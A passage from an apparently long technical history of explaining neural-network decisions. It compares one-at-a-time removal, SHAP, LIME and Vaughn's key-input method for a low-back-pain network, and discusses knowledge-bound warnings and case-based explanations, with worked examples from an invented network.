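Removing findings in groups would solve this, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of inputs. With Baxt's 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups for each patient. The doctor would also need some summary of the results.

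### Patients who could not exist

A changed record may also describe an impossible patient. Suppose that in the invented network A means "temperature above 38 °C" and B means "temperature above 39 °C". For the patient with A, B and C, removing A alone describes someone whose temperature is above 39 but not above 38. The network still returns an output, 0.557, and the class is still "disease". A realistic test would remove the fever entirely, which means removing both A and B. This lowers the output to 0.249 and changes the class, so the classification depended on the fever even though no single change shows it.

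Real networks used codings like this. In Hayashi's liver network, switching off only the first of the three units for a highly abnormal test result would create a record that no real test could produce.

Changing one input at a time can produce records unlike any in the training data, and training does not ensure that the network's outputs for them are sensible. The measured effect accurately describes the network's formula but may not apply to any real patient. Saito and Nakano's restriction to medically meaningful combinations was an early safeguard, but it required someone to know which combinations were meaningful.

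### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is now one of the most widely used methods for explaining individual predictions. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. For M inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

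where S runs over all groups of inputs that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. In other words, the program adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how much the output changes when input i arrives, and averages the changes. Approximations and shortcuts make this practical for larger models.

If "unknown" means "absent" in the invented network, each finding has a Shapley value of 0.229 for the patient with all four findings. The four values add up to 0.916, the whole rise from 0.081 to 0.997. SHAP therefore avoids the misleading result that none of the findings mattered.

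Equal credit does not show that the findings were redundant. The four findings would also receive equal credit if the network required all of them for the diagnosis, but then losing any one would reverse the conclusion. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether inputs reinforce or duplicate one another.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses a method close to the relation factors of 1988. It compares an input's effect on its own with its effect when the patient's other values are in place. The method labels the input "amplified" if the other values strengthen its effect, "redundant" if they weaken it and can largely replace it, and "gated" if they weaken it without replacing it. The table applies these rules to the invented network, using a patient with no findings as the comparison and 0.03 as the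 smallest effect that counts.

| Patient | Finding | Fall in output if removed | Shapley value | Oh's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A or B | 0.396 | 0.338 | amplified |
| A, B and C | C | 0.111 | 0.196 | redundant |
| All four | any one | 0.044 | 0.229 | redundant |

On eight real data sets, 45 to 57 per cent of pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that smoking had a large effect by itself, and the additional effect of its interaction with other inputs changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. Baxt's two peaks had shown the same kind of dependence, but Oh's method shows it for one person at a time.

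*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves that a single number for each interaction cannot represent unique, redundant and reinforcing effects together. The proof uses a system with three yes/no inputs whose output depends on whether an odd number of them are on.

*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) keeps the whole distribution of effects, as Baxt did. The program adds inputs in random order and records what each contributes. If several inputs carry the same information, only the first one added contributes anything, which gives the distribution an L shape. In the invented network, A can raise the output by 0.593 when it is added just after B, but by only 0.044 when it is added last. The average of 0.229 does not show this range.

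### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, changes many inputs at once. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes how LIME creates random variations of the case, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the network's answers. If the simple model is a weighted sum, its coefficients are the explanation.

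LIME's result depends on how quickly its weights fall with distance. For the invented network's patient with all four findings, if LIME considers only the closest variations, those with one finding removed, each coefficient is 0.044, the same as in one-at-a-time analysis. If LIME gives all 16 combinations equal weight, each coefficient is 0.29. Both are correct summaries of the same network, and the user's choice of neighbourhood determines which one the doctor sees.

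*Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that this choice is difficult when there are many inputs, and that LIME's results differ between runs because it generates the variations at random. The usual way of generating them ignores dependencies between inputs, so LIME too can test impossible cases.

For text, LIME normally deletes random words, which leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. Its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate relevant items from irrelevant ones, was 34 to 135 per cent higher than standard LIME's. The gain suggests that unrealistic test cases caused much of LIME's problem with text.

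### Filling in unknown inputs in SHAP

SHAP has to give the network a value for every input, including those it treats as unknown. The marginal approach keeps the known values from the person's record and takes the others from someone else's. The most common SHAP packages work this way, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a 35-year-old who wants to know why a loan application was refused. The applicant's record includes age and a "life stage" that depends entirely on age. Kernel SHAP, a common version of the method, combines the applicant's age with another person's life stage and so tests the model on a 35-year-old in the "older" group. It ranks life stage as the main reason, with a value of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allow only combinations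 that satisfy the rule linking age to life stage, the value of life stage falls to zero and age becomes the main reason. They calculated the values exactly, so the difference is not due to sampling error.

The RelShap method finds such rules in the database and the data. It works well for strict rules, like the one in the temperature example. Francis's inflation measures are harder to handle because they were closely related, but none exactly determined another.

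The conditional approach handles looser relationships by choosing values for the unknown inputs that are realistic given the known ones. The program must estimate which values are realistic, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that errors in this estimate carry over into the explanation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pre-trained for data in tables to make these estimates.

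Even with perfect estimates, conditional SHAP can misrepresent how the network works. Suppose a fifth finding, E, is present exactly when A is, but the network gives E a weight of zero. Marginal SHAP gives E no credit, while conditional SHAP gives it as much credit as A because the two findings carry the same information. This would mislead a doctor looking for faults in the network, since changing E in the record has no effect on the output. Researchers describe the marginal approach as "true to the model" and the conditional approach as "true to the data".

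In credit scoring, where age, length of time as a customer and account balance are often correlated, marginal and conditional values can give contradictory explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting marginal values by default for models built from decision trees, and also discussing conditional values when inputs have a meaningful structural relationship. This advice is sensible if the aim is to explain the model, but users need to know about the relationship before they can follow it.

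Speed and clarity also influence the choice. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), a study of materials such as explosives, uses marginal values to save computing time but acknowledges that they ignore dependence between inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) had analysts compare several versions of SHAP. The version the analysts found clearest draws every unknown input independently, which produces even more impossible cases than the usual marginal approach.

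## Ranking the inputs behind one decision: back pain and life assurance

In 1996, Marylin Vaughn, a researcher at the Royal Military College of Science in Shrivenham, part of Cranfield University, published a method for explaining a network's decisions. It finds the hidden units that led to a conclusion, then the inputs that activated those units, and ranks these inputs by importance. Vaughn called them key inputs, meaning the inputs that the network actually used. Changing an input and watching the output, by contrast, does not show what happens inside the network.

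Vaughn's group applied the method to two networks, one that assessed applicants for life assurance and one that diagnosed patients with low back pain. Students at the college had already worked on both problems, in a 1991 undergraduate project on life-assurance underwriting and in Steven Cavill's 1994 master's project on back pain. Cavill later co-wrote most of the papers.

By 2001 the method had grown into a software package, which Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues describe in *A full explanation facility for a MLP network that classifies low-back-pain patients*. The program explains any single case as a ranked list of key inputs, in text and as a graph. It also summarises each class in a profile, derives rules from the training cases, and warns the user when a new case lies outside the network's knowledge bounds, the parts of the input space where the network classified training cases correctly.

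### From the conclusion back to the findings

The facility works on any standard MLP with yes/no inputs. Unlike MACIE, it lets a developer train an ordinary network and add the explanations afterwards.

To explain a case, the program starts from the network's conclusion and looks for the hidden units that acted as feature detectors, which are units that respond to some pattern in the inputs. It then traces which inputs activated these detectors and ranks those inputs. As with Hayashi's rules, the doctor sees only the inputs.

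The invented network's patient with A, B and C shows the idea. The total that reaches the output unit is

6 × 0.731 + 6 × 0.269 − 3 = 4.39 + 1.61 − 3 = 3.00

and s(3.00) is 0.953, so the conclusion is "disease". H1 contributes 4.39 and H2 contributes 1.61. A and B activate H1, and C activates H2. A and B therefore come first in the ranking, and C comes third.

The order is clear in this case, but the gaps between ranks depend on how the program measures importance. If it divides each hidden unit's contribution equally among the findings that activated the unit, A and B receive 2.19 each and C receives 1.61, so C looks about three-quarters as important as A. If it measures how far the output falls when a finding is removed, the figures are 0.396 for A and B and 0.111 for C, so C looks less than a third as important. Both methods would produce the same text list, "A, B, C", but different bar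 graphs.

Vaughn and colleagues describe the ranked list as a non-linear data relationship. Each patient needs a separate ranking because a finding's effect depends on the patient's other findings.

### Which hidden units count

C's place in the list depends on whether H2 counts as a feature detector. H2's activation is only 0.269, so a program that counted only hidden units at or above 0.5 would skip it and never reach C. Yet H2 contributes more than a quarter of the positive total at the output, and C raises the output from 0.842 to 0.953.

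A more generous program could count every hidden unit that some finding has activated and that pushes the output towards the conclusion. The two tests give quite different explanations:

| Patient | Output | Key inputs if detectors must reach 0.5 | Key inputs if every supporting unit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.842 | A, B | A, B |
| A, B and C | 0.953 | A, B | A, B, C |
| A and C | 0.557 | none | A, C |
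| All four | 0.997 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The stricter test works worst for the patient with A and C. Both hidden units are at 0.269, so the program would find no detectors and could not explain the network's diagnosis. For the patient with A, B and C, omitting C is easier to defend, since A and B are enough for the diagnosis whatever the other findings are. But then the list gives the facts that are enough for the diagnosis, which is what Gallant and Levey asked for, rather than the facts the network used.

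Vaughn's group did use a cut-off of 0.5, but to locate a case among the training cases, not to define a feature detector. *A Data Visualization Method for Investigating the Reliability* (Vaughn, Taylor and colleagues, 2002) divides the possible inputs into decision regions according to which hidden units are at or above 0.5 and which are below. Vaughn describes the method as tracing the inputs that activate the detectors, which is compatible with both tests in the table. The loss of C would therefore be a fault of one way of carrying out the method, not an established fault of Vaughn's facility.

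### The back-pain network

The patients came from the Princess Margaret Hospital in Swindon. Vaughn and colleagues collected data on over two hundred people with low back pain, including their symptoms, demographic details, physical examinations, clinical assessments and the results of outcome measures. They converted all of this into binary inputs. The surgeons gave each patient a presumptive diagnosis from three broad categories:

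- simple low back pain
- nerve root pain, which comes from an irritated or compressed nerve where it leaves the spine
- abnormal illness behaviour, in which a patient's complaints and reactions are out of proportion to the physical disease.

The third category matters to surgeons because spinal surgery is unlikely to help if the spine is not the main problem. Michael Foy, a consultant orthopaedic surgeon at the hospital and a co-author of the papers, told Times Higher Education (*Backing up backs*, 2000) that the team hoped to learn from patients who did badly after technically adequate operations, and so choose patients for surgery more carefully. Foy also hoped that earlier diagnosis would let general practitioners manage more back problems themselves.

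The network had 48 inputs, five hidden units and three outputs, one for each diagnosis. Vaughn and colleagues trained it on 97 randomly selected patients and tested it on 99 others. It agreed with the surgeons on 96 of the training patients (99 per cent) and 76 of the test patients (77 per cent).

The 22-point gap is not surprising, because a network of this shape has 263 adjustable weights and biases, almost three for every training patient, and could fit many peculiarities of individual records. Still, 77 per cent is much better than always diagnosing nerve root pain, the most common diagnosis, which accounted for 45 of the 97 training patients, or 46 per cent. With 99 test patients, the sampling uncertainty is about eight points either way. Vaughn and colleagues call the result the "best generalized test". If they used these 99 patients to choose the best of several networks, 77 per cent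 would be somewhat too high an estimate of accuracy for new patients.

Performance was fairly even across the three diagnoses. Adding up the results for each class's decision regions gives 24 correct out of 32 test patients for simple back pain, 34 out of 45 for nerve root pain and 18 out of 22 for abnormal illness behaviour.

Vaughn and colleagues thought the network was clinically valuable because it classified patients with abnormal illness behaviour better than the orthopaedic surgeons did. The 2002 paper gives no figures for this comparison. The surgeons supplied the diagnoses that the network learned to reproduce, so agreement with those diagnoses cannot show that the network is better than the surgeons. Testing the claim requires a separate standard, such as a later and more careful diagnosis of the same patients.

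An explanation might be especially useful for this diagnosis, because a doctor who tells a patient that the pain is out of proportion to any physical disease needs better grounds than a network's numerical output.

### Hidden units in real patients

The published results for the 196 patients also show that a cut-off of 0.5 can lose information about how strongly the network supports a diagnosis. Two of the test patients had the first four hidden units above 0.5 and the fifth below it. The network correctly classified both as having nerve root pain, but very weakly for one and with medium strength for the other. ("Medium" means an output of at least 0.5 for the chosen diagnosis and less than 0.25 for the others.) An explanation based only on which hidden units were above the cut-off could not account for this difference.

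However, the problem of the patient with A and C did not arise in its extreme form, because all 196 patients had at least one hidden unit above 0.5.

Hidden units that are low can matter as much as those that are high. In every decision region that belonged to abnormal illness behaviour, the first two hidden units were above 0.5 and the fourth was below. Patients with all three units above 0.5 fell in regions that belonged to other diagnoses. The table pairs patterns that differ only in the fourth unit, H4, and counts training and test patients together.

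| Other units above 0.5 | Diagnosis with H4 below 0.5 | Patients | Diagnosis with H4 above 0.5 | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | abnormal illness behaviour | 24 | simple back pain | 5 |
| H1, H2, H3 | abnormal illness behaviour | 14 | nerve root pain | 3 |
| H1, H2, H5 | abnormal illness behaviour | 1 | simple back pain | 11 |

The numbers on the right are small, and for the five patients in the first row the output for abnormal illness behaviour was nearly as high as the output for simple back pain. Even so, the pattern is the same in all three rows. An explanation of why the network selected abnormal illness behaviour would have to include whatever kept H4 low, which a list of the inputs that activated H1 and H2 would leave out.

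What kept H4 low could be a finding that the patient did not have. A binary input of 0 adds nothing to any sum, so a program that traces only active inputs cannot find it. Consider a single unit with two findings, X and Z:

output = s(3X − 4Z − 1)

A patient with X but not Z has an output of s(2) = 0.881. X is the only active input, so the explanation is "because of X". But a patient with both findings has an output of s(−2) = 0.119 and gets the opposite conclusion, so the first patient's diagnosis depended on the absence of Z as much as on the presence of X. A complete ranking of key inputs must be able to include "Z is absent".

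For some training patients, the output for the correct diagnosis was only marginally higher than one of the other two. A ranked list for the winning diagnosis describes the evidence in its favour. When the decision is close, a surgeon would also want the list for the runner-up, because some findings may support both diagnoses and so not help to distinguish them.

### Class profiles

A surgeon can read one ranked list in a minute, but reading 97 would not give a clear picture of the network, so Vaughn's group combined them. The program ranks the key inputs for every training case, groups the cases by diagnosis and averages the rankings within each group. The result for each diagnosis is a class profile, a single ranked list of the inputs the network typically uses to reach it.

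Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues (1998), in *Interpretation and knowledge discovery from a MLP network*, proposed that medical experts should check the network by reviewing these profiles. If the inputs at the top of the profile for nerve root pain are the ones a specialist would look for, the network has probably learned something sensible about that condition. If an irrelevant detail ranks near the top, the developers know where to look for a fault.

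Class profiles serve a similar purpose to Saito and Nakano's earlier relation factors for headache and share their main weakness, which is that an average may not match any actual patient. If half the patients with a disease have A and B and the other half have C and D, the profile will contain all four findings, although no patient had more than two. An expert who approved each finding separately would not discover which ones the network combined. The individual lists keep some of this information, so a developer can check them when a profile looks odd.

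Checking a profile against medical opinion tests whether the profile is plausible. It can also give some evidence of whether the profile is faithful to the network, but only if the ranking procedure is sound. If the procedure left out inputs that the network relied on, the profile could look medically plausible even though it omitted them.

### Patients with the wrong diagnosis

The profiles helped find faults in the data as well as in the network. Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues (2000) report in *The Use of a Knowledge Discovery Method* that checking the profiles uncovered four training patients whom the clinicians had misdiagnosed and two whose cases were irrelevant to the task. If the training set was about as large as the one in the 2002 paper, these six patients made up roughly 6 per cent of it.

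Accuracy alone might never have revealed these errors, because a flexible network can learn to reproduce a wrong diagnosis just as it learns the right ones, and the case then counts as a success. But to reproduce the wrong diagnosis, the network has to rely on something in that patient's record. The key inputs for the case are then likely to look strange beside those of other patients with the same diagnosis, which gives the experts a reason to reread the record.

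Vaughn and colleagues then looked at the test patients on whom the network had disagreed with the clinicians. They produced explanations for these cases and compared them with the profiles that the experts had by then approved. In a number of the cases, they concluded that the clinicians, rather than the network, had made the mistake.

This is the project's best evidence that the explanations were useful, since they led people to errors in real records. It is weaker evidence of the network's accuracy because the check was one-sided. When experts re-examine only the cases in which the network and the clinicians disagree, their corrections can raise the network's score but not lower it. If the surgeons had reversed five of the 23 disagreements in the 2002 test set, for example, the score would have risen from 77 to 82 per cent. Some of the 76 agreements may have been shared mistakes, so a fair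 correction would require the experts to re-examine those too, preferably without knowing the network's conclusion. The experts were not independent either, as three of the authors worked at the hospital that supplied the patients.

The group also used the class profiles to build a smaller network with about half as many inputs, which performed only marginally worse on the test cases. Vaughn and colleagues call it "more optimal", which makes sense if roughly halving what doctors must record about each patient is worth a small loss of accuracy. The 48-input network, which the 2002 paper also calls optimal, may be this smaller one.

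The smaller network's success shows that the discarded inputs were not essential for predicting the diagnosis, but it does not prove that the original network made no use of them. Many facts about back pain overlap, so a retrained network can rely on a similar input instead of a discarded one, just as Francis's six measures of inflation could replace one another.

### Rules from training cases

Vaughn's group also derived if-then rules from the ranked lists, inducing each rule directly from the list for one training case. They emphasised that this method avoids searching through combinations of inputs. With 48 inputs there are 1,128 pairs, 17,296 sets of three and 194,580 sets of four, and a useful medical rule may need more than four conditions.

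A ranking reduces the number of combinations a program has to check to find a rule. For the invented network's patient with A, B and C, the program could go down the list and add one finding at a time until it has a sufficient set. It would stop after two checks, at A and B, which gives the rule "if A and B, then disease". With one rule from each case, the back-pain network's 97 training patients would yield at most 97 rules, and fewer once the program removed duplicates.

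Vaughn and colleagues call a rule obtained from a training case valid, but a rule can be valid for the training data without being valid for the network. Suppose every training patient with A also has at least one other finding. The rule "if A, then disease" is then correct for the whole training set. But for a new patient with only A, the network outputs 0.249 and concludes "no disease". A rule that satisfies Gallant's or Levey's test holds for every possible patient, a much stronger guarantee that requires a program to check the bounds.

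The choice of feature detectors also affects the rules. Suppose the training data for the invented network contain all 16 combinations. If detectors must reach 0.5, the four patients with one finding from each pair have no key inputs and produce no rules. The other patients with the disease may produce as few as two rules, "A and B" and "C and D". If these two rules are treated as a complete description of the disease, their fidelity is the 75 per cent calculated earlier. If every supporting hidden unit counts as a detector, the program can find a rule for each of the six pairs, and fidelity rises to 100 per cent.

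Even the better version depends on which patients are in the training data. Without the four patients who have one finding from each pair, the program may well never produce the rule "if A and C, then disease". A patient with A, B and C satisfies that rule, but A and B rank higher and are enough for the conclusion, so the program stops before it reaches C. Starting from real cases saves a great deal of searching and avoids rules about impossible patients, but the rules may omit combinations that would be enough for the network to reach a conclusion if no case in the training data required them.

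### Life assurance

The life-assurance network came first. In *Interpretation and knowledge discovery from a multilayer perceptron network*, Vaughn, Ong and Cavill (1997) used an MLP that sorted applicants for whole life assurance into standard and non-standard risks. A whole life policy pays out whenever the holder dies, so the insurer must judge how long an applicant is likely to live. It typically accepts standard applicants at its ordinary premium, and charges non-standard applicants more or refuses them.

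The procedure was the same as for back pain. Vaughn and colleagues found and ranked the key inputs behind the network's classifications, and expressed what the network had learned as data relationships and rules. They compared these with the training data and concluded that the network "learns sensibly and effectively". The next year, Vaughn, Ong and Cavill (1998) published a paper on the rules for the same task, *Direct Rule Extraction from a MLP Network*.

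Comparing the rules with the training data is a reasonable first check, because a rule that contradicted the records of past applicants would suggest a fault in either the network or the explanation method. But rules can match the training data even if the network reached its answers in another way, as the single unit without a hidden layer showed for the invented network. And if past underwriters had treated some group of applicants unfairly, a network that copied them would also pass this check.

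Vaughn and colleagues thought the method could be used to check a network during training and to interpret individual cases once the network was in service. They also saw important implications for safety-critical systems. Life assurance is a good test of how well the method interprets individual cases, because an applicant who has to pay more has an obvious interest in knowing why.

A ranked list shows this applicant which facts counted most, but not necessarily what would have changed the decision. Suppose the invented network assessed applicants, with A, B, C and D as risk factors and "non-standard" in place of "disease". An applicant with A, B and C is given a list with A at the top, finds that A is a clerical error, and has the insurer correct it. The output falls from 0.953 to 0.557, but the applicant is still a non-standard risk because of B and C. If the list had contained only A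 and B, the applicant would have had no warning that C could keep the premium high.

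## Comparing a new case with the training cases

A surgeon deciding how far to trust a diagnosis needs to know how the new patient compares with the ones the network learned from. A ranked list of key inputs doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether the training data contained dozens of similar patients or none. Vaughn's program warned surgeons when a patient was unlike the training cases, a task known as novelty detection. Other programs retrieved a similar past patient and presented that patient's record as the explanation.

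### Decision regions and knowledge bounds

Vaughn's warning relies on decision regions, the groups of records that put the same hidden units at or above 0.5. The program labels each region with a code that has a 1 for those units and a 0 for the others. The back-pain network's five hidden units allow 32 codes, such as 01011. A hidden unit's activation is 0.5 when its weighted sum, including the bias, is zero. The points where this happens form a flat boundary in the 48-dimensional space of possible records, and the five boundaries divide the space into the regions.

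After training, the program runs every training case through the network and records the codes. The regions that contain correctly classified training cases form the knowledge bounds, and the program gives a warning when a new patient falls outside them. The warning is based on the hypothesis that classifications are reliable inside the bounds and potentially unreliable outside them, which Vaughn, Taylor and colleagues examined in *Investigating the reliability of a low-back-pain MLP* (2001).

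The 97 training patients occupied only 12 of the 32 regions, and 68 of them fell in just three, one for each diagnosis. Vaughn and colleagues also looked at how the regions were arranged. Two regions are neighbours if their codes differ in one digit. Regions with the same diagnosis formed chains of neighbours, or "threads", and the output became less clear-cut where one diagnosis gave way to another. One thread leads from nerve root pain to abnormal illness behaviour:

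| Code | Network's diagnosis | Training patients | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00010 | nerve root pain | 1 | mixed with simple back pain |
| 00110 | nerve root pain | 37 | very strong |
| 10110 | nerve root pain | 6 | strong, some abnormal illness behaviour |
| 10100 | nerve root pain | 1 | mixed with abnormal illness behaviour |
| 11100 | abnormal illness behaviour | 6 | medium, some nerve root pain |

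A patient with the code 10100 is inside the knowledge bounds and triggers no warning, but is on the border between two diagnoses. The code could therefore give a surgeon more information than the warning does.

### Warnings and errors among the test patients

Of the 99 test patients, 96 were inside the bounds. The other three were each alone in a region that no training patient had occupied. The counts for each region show how the warnings compare with the network's mistakes:

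| Test patients | Number | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the bounds | 96 | 22 | 23% |
| Outside the bounds | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The warning would have caught one of the 23 errors and cast doubt on two correct diagnoses. Vaughn and colleagues concluded that the network is partly reliable in regions between familiar ones, but three patients are too few to support even that conclusion with much confidence.

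The comparison also depends on region 30, whose code is 11110. Clinicians diagnosed its only training patient with simple back pain, but the network diagnosed nerve root pain. The 2002 paper defines the knowledge bounds in one place as the regions that contain training examples and in another as those that contain correctly classified training examples. Region 30 is outside the bounds under the second definition. Vaughn and colleagues suggest that it could count as inside because the network correctly diagnosed the two test patients who fell there, and the figure of 96 includes these two. If region 30 is outside, the warning covers five patients, one of them misdiagnosed (20 per cent), compared with 22 of the 94 inside (23 per cent), so the patients with warnings have the lower error rate. Using the test results to decide the region's status is also circular, because the warning is supposed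 to predict those results.

These data therefore do not show that the warning separates reliable diagnoses from unreliable ones. The test was also not very hard, because the patients were selected at random and few of them were likely to be unusual. A better test would include patients from another hospital, people with a different illness, or records with typing errors.

The number of training patients in a region may be a better guide. In the three most populated regions, the network was right about 51 of 62 test patients (82 per cent), compared with 23 of 34 (68 per cent) in the remaining regions inside the bounds. Three regions were inside the bounds because of a single training patient each, and the network was right about four of the eight test patients there. A warning for every region with fewer than two correctly classified training patients would have flagged 13 test patients, including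 five of the 23 that the network got wrong. This rule is based on the same results, so a fair test would need new patients.

The three patients outside the bounds were also all in regions whose neighbours had two different diagnoses. The code 01110, for example, differs by one digit from both 00110, the main region for nerve root pain, and 01010, which belongs to simple back pain. A surgeon would find "between nerve root pain and simple back pain" a more useful message than "unfamiliar".

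### What the code leaves out

In the invented network, two patients can fall in the same region but be classified differently. A patient with A and C has hidden activations of 0.269 and 0.269, and a patient with no findings has 0.047 and 0.047, so both have the code 00. The network's output is 0.557 for the first patient, which it classifies as "disease", and 0.081 for the second, which it classifies as "no disease". Nine of the 16 combinations of findings share this code, and the network classifies five of them as "no disease" and four as "disease".

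Suppose that every training patient with the code 00 had at most one finding, and that the network classified them all correctly. The region is then inside the knowledge bounds because the training patients in it were healthy. A new patient with A and C has the same code and triggers no warning, although the network's conclusion is "disease" and no training patient with that code had the disease.

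The warning can also appear when the network's output is strongest. Only a patient with all four findings has the code 11. If the training data included no such patient, the program warns that the diagnosis may be unreliable, even though the output is 0.997. The case is new, but the patient has the same findings as training patients with the disease, plus one more.

The back-pain results list a single diagnosis for each region, so they show no sign of the mixture found in region 00. But the regions are very large, because the network's 48 yes/no inputs allow about 281 trillion different records, or almost nine trillion per region on average. Most of these records describe patients who could not exist, and such a record can easily have the same code as a real patient, so the warning does not reliably catch typing errors.

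The activations still contain much of the lost detail. Vaughn and colleagues point out that a patient with an activation of 0.4 is much closer to the boundary than one with 0.1, although both get a 0. A program that keeps the exact activations can measure how far apart two patients are.

### Measuring similarity inside the network

Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using a trained model in this way to find the training cases most similar to a new one. They thought the approach suited medicine, where it is important to understand the predictions of complex models. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe how it worked for an MLP that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The program recorded the hidden activations of the new patient, x, and of each training patient, z,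 and calculated the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

d(x, z) = √( Σⱼ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(z))² )

Here hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j. The training patient with the smallest distance served as the explanation. Caruana and colleagues did not publish detailed results or a trial with users.

For the invented network's patient with A and C, the method ranks some possible past patients as follows:

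| Past patient | Findings that differ | Distance in the hidden layer | Network's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 4 | 0 | disease |
| A only | 1 | 0.222 | no disease |
| No findings | 2 | 0.313 | no disease |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.462 | disease |
| A and B | 2 | 0.512 | disease |

The patient with B and D is a perfect match, even though the two patients have no finding in common. The match accurately reflects how the network works, because A and B have the same weights, as do C and D, and everything after the hidden layer is identical for both patients. But a doctor would probably find the match baffling. Keane and Kenny suggest that few researchers pursued the approach because similarity in the hidden layer seems less transparent than similarity in the inputs.

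If the hospital has no past patient with exactly one finding from each pair, the nearest match is someone with a single finding, for whom the network outputs "no disease". Even a patient with no findings is closer than one with A, B and C. The program must then either present a case that contradicts the conclusion or skip the nearest cases.

The result also depends on which layer of the network the program uses to measure similarity. Modern networks have many layers, and *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) proposes a way to find similar training images without choosing a layer or calculating distances in it.

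### Weighting the inputs instead

At about the same time, a South Korean group at KAIST compared the inputs for patients or products directly, but gave more weight to inputs that had more effect on the network's output. Keane and Kenny describe four of the group's weighting schemes. One, called "sensitivity", uses the average size of an input's one-at-a-time effect over the training cases. It was one of the two that seemed to work best, although results varied between data sets. The weights were the same for every case, which is a disadvantage when an input's effect varies between patients.

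Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, calculated new weights for each case. Their network estimated the alcohol level in a person's blood from weight, sex, meals, time spent drinking and the number of units drunk. To explain an estimate, the program:

1. fits a local model, much as LIME later did, to the network's estimates for records with one value changed
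2. uses the size of each coefficient in this model as that input's weight in a search for the most similar person in the training data
3. prints the important inputs and explains the differences between the two people.

Nugent and Cunningham's program used the local model mainly to choose a real person. Two of their examples, all of them men who had eaten lunch, show the results:

| | First man | Retrieved case | Second man | Retrieved case |
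|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 79 | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Time drinking (minutes) | 200 | 270 | 60 | 60 |
| Units of alcohol | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Alcohol level | 26 (estimate) | 21 | 12 (estimate) | 14 |

For the first man, the program prints that the longer time and the smaller amount both lower the level in the retrieved case. For the second, it prints that the lower weight raises it. In a third example, the man has drunk nothing, and the program lists the amount as the only important input. This is correct, since body weight has no effect on the blood alcohol of someone who hasn't drunk, but a single set of input weights for everybody would not have shown this.

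The first explanation, however, does not mention that the retrieved man is 9 kg lighter, which should raise his alcohol level. Yet the program does mention a difference of only 5 kg for the second man. Since alcohol is diluted in the body's water, weight should matter more after ten units than after five. The cause could be the network, the local model or the cut-off below which the program ignores a difference, and a user cannot tell which. Nugent and Cunningham judged all three explanations convincing, but their article reports no test with users.

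In the invented network, changing one finding at a time for the patient with A and C gives weights of about 0.31 each for A and C and 0.40 each for B and D. The distance to another patient is the sum of the weights of the findings that differ. By this measure, the patient with B and D is the least similar of all 16 combinations, with a distance of 1.41, although the hidden-layer method treated the same patient as a perfect match. Even within one network, which past case is most similar depends on the measure chosen.

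### Choosing what to show the doctor

Pádraig Cunningham's group in Dublin had first used training cases to choose rules. In *Explaining Predictions from a Neural Network Ensemble One at a Time* (2002), Wall, Cunningham and Walsh used records of 132 children with bronchiolitis, a chest infection, to decide which children should stay in hospital overnight. An ensemble of several networks voted on each child, and they derived a set of if-then rules from each network.

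To explain a decision, the program kept only the rules that applied to the child and supported the winning conclusion. It then checked how typical the child was of the training cases that each rule had classified correctly. For a measurement x, the misfit was

|x − μ| / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement in those training cases. The worst misfit among a rule's conditions counted for the whole rule, and the program presented the best-fitting rules first. To break ties, it chose short rules for admissions and long ones for discharges. The doctor on the project had suggested this because one worrying symptom can be enough to keep a child in hospital, while a discharge requires that nothing is wrong.

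The ensembles were correct for about 73 per cent of the children on average, and single networks for about 69 per cent. The rules agreed with their networks in 84 per cent of cases. The program explained the conclusion that the rule sets voted for, which could differ from the ensemble's.

The doctor, who had also supplied the data and co-written the paper, rated 60 rules for ten children and accepted 90 per cent of them as correct explanations. Six were excellent. One of these recommended discharge for a child with no dehydration, no drawing-in of the chest, oxygen saturation above 92.4 per cent and a low value on one other measurement. Wall and colleagues considered the 60 rules more useful than 17 others that came from a single decision tree for the whole ensemble. The 60 included more good rules, but only 10 per cent were excellent, compared with 12 per cent (two rules) of the 17. A follow-up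 article, *Explaining the output of ensembles in medical decision support* (2003), argued that explaining one case at a time meets the needs of medical decision support, and also covered treatment with anticoagulant drugs.

The group later turned from rules to past cases. Nugent and Cunningham argued that rules force a choice between fidelity and simplicity, while a past case is equally easy to read however complicated the network is. Users are also unlikely to dispute that the past case happened. Walsh and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, describe a bronchiolitis adviser that presents past cases with a text about their relevance and an estimate of its confidence. ("CBR" stands for case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones.)

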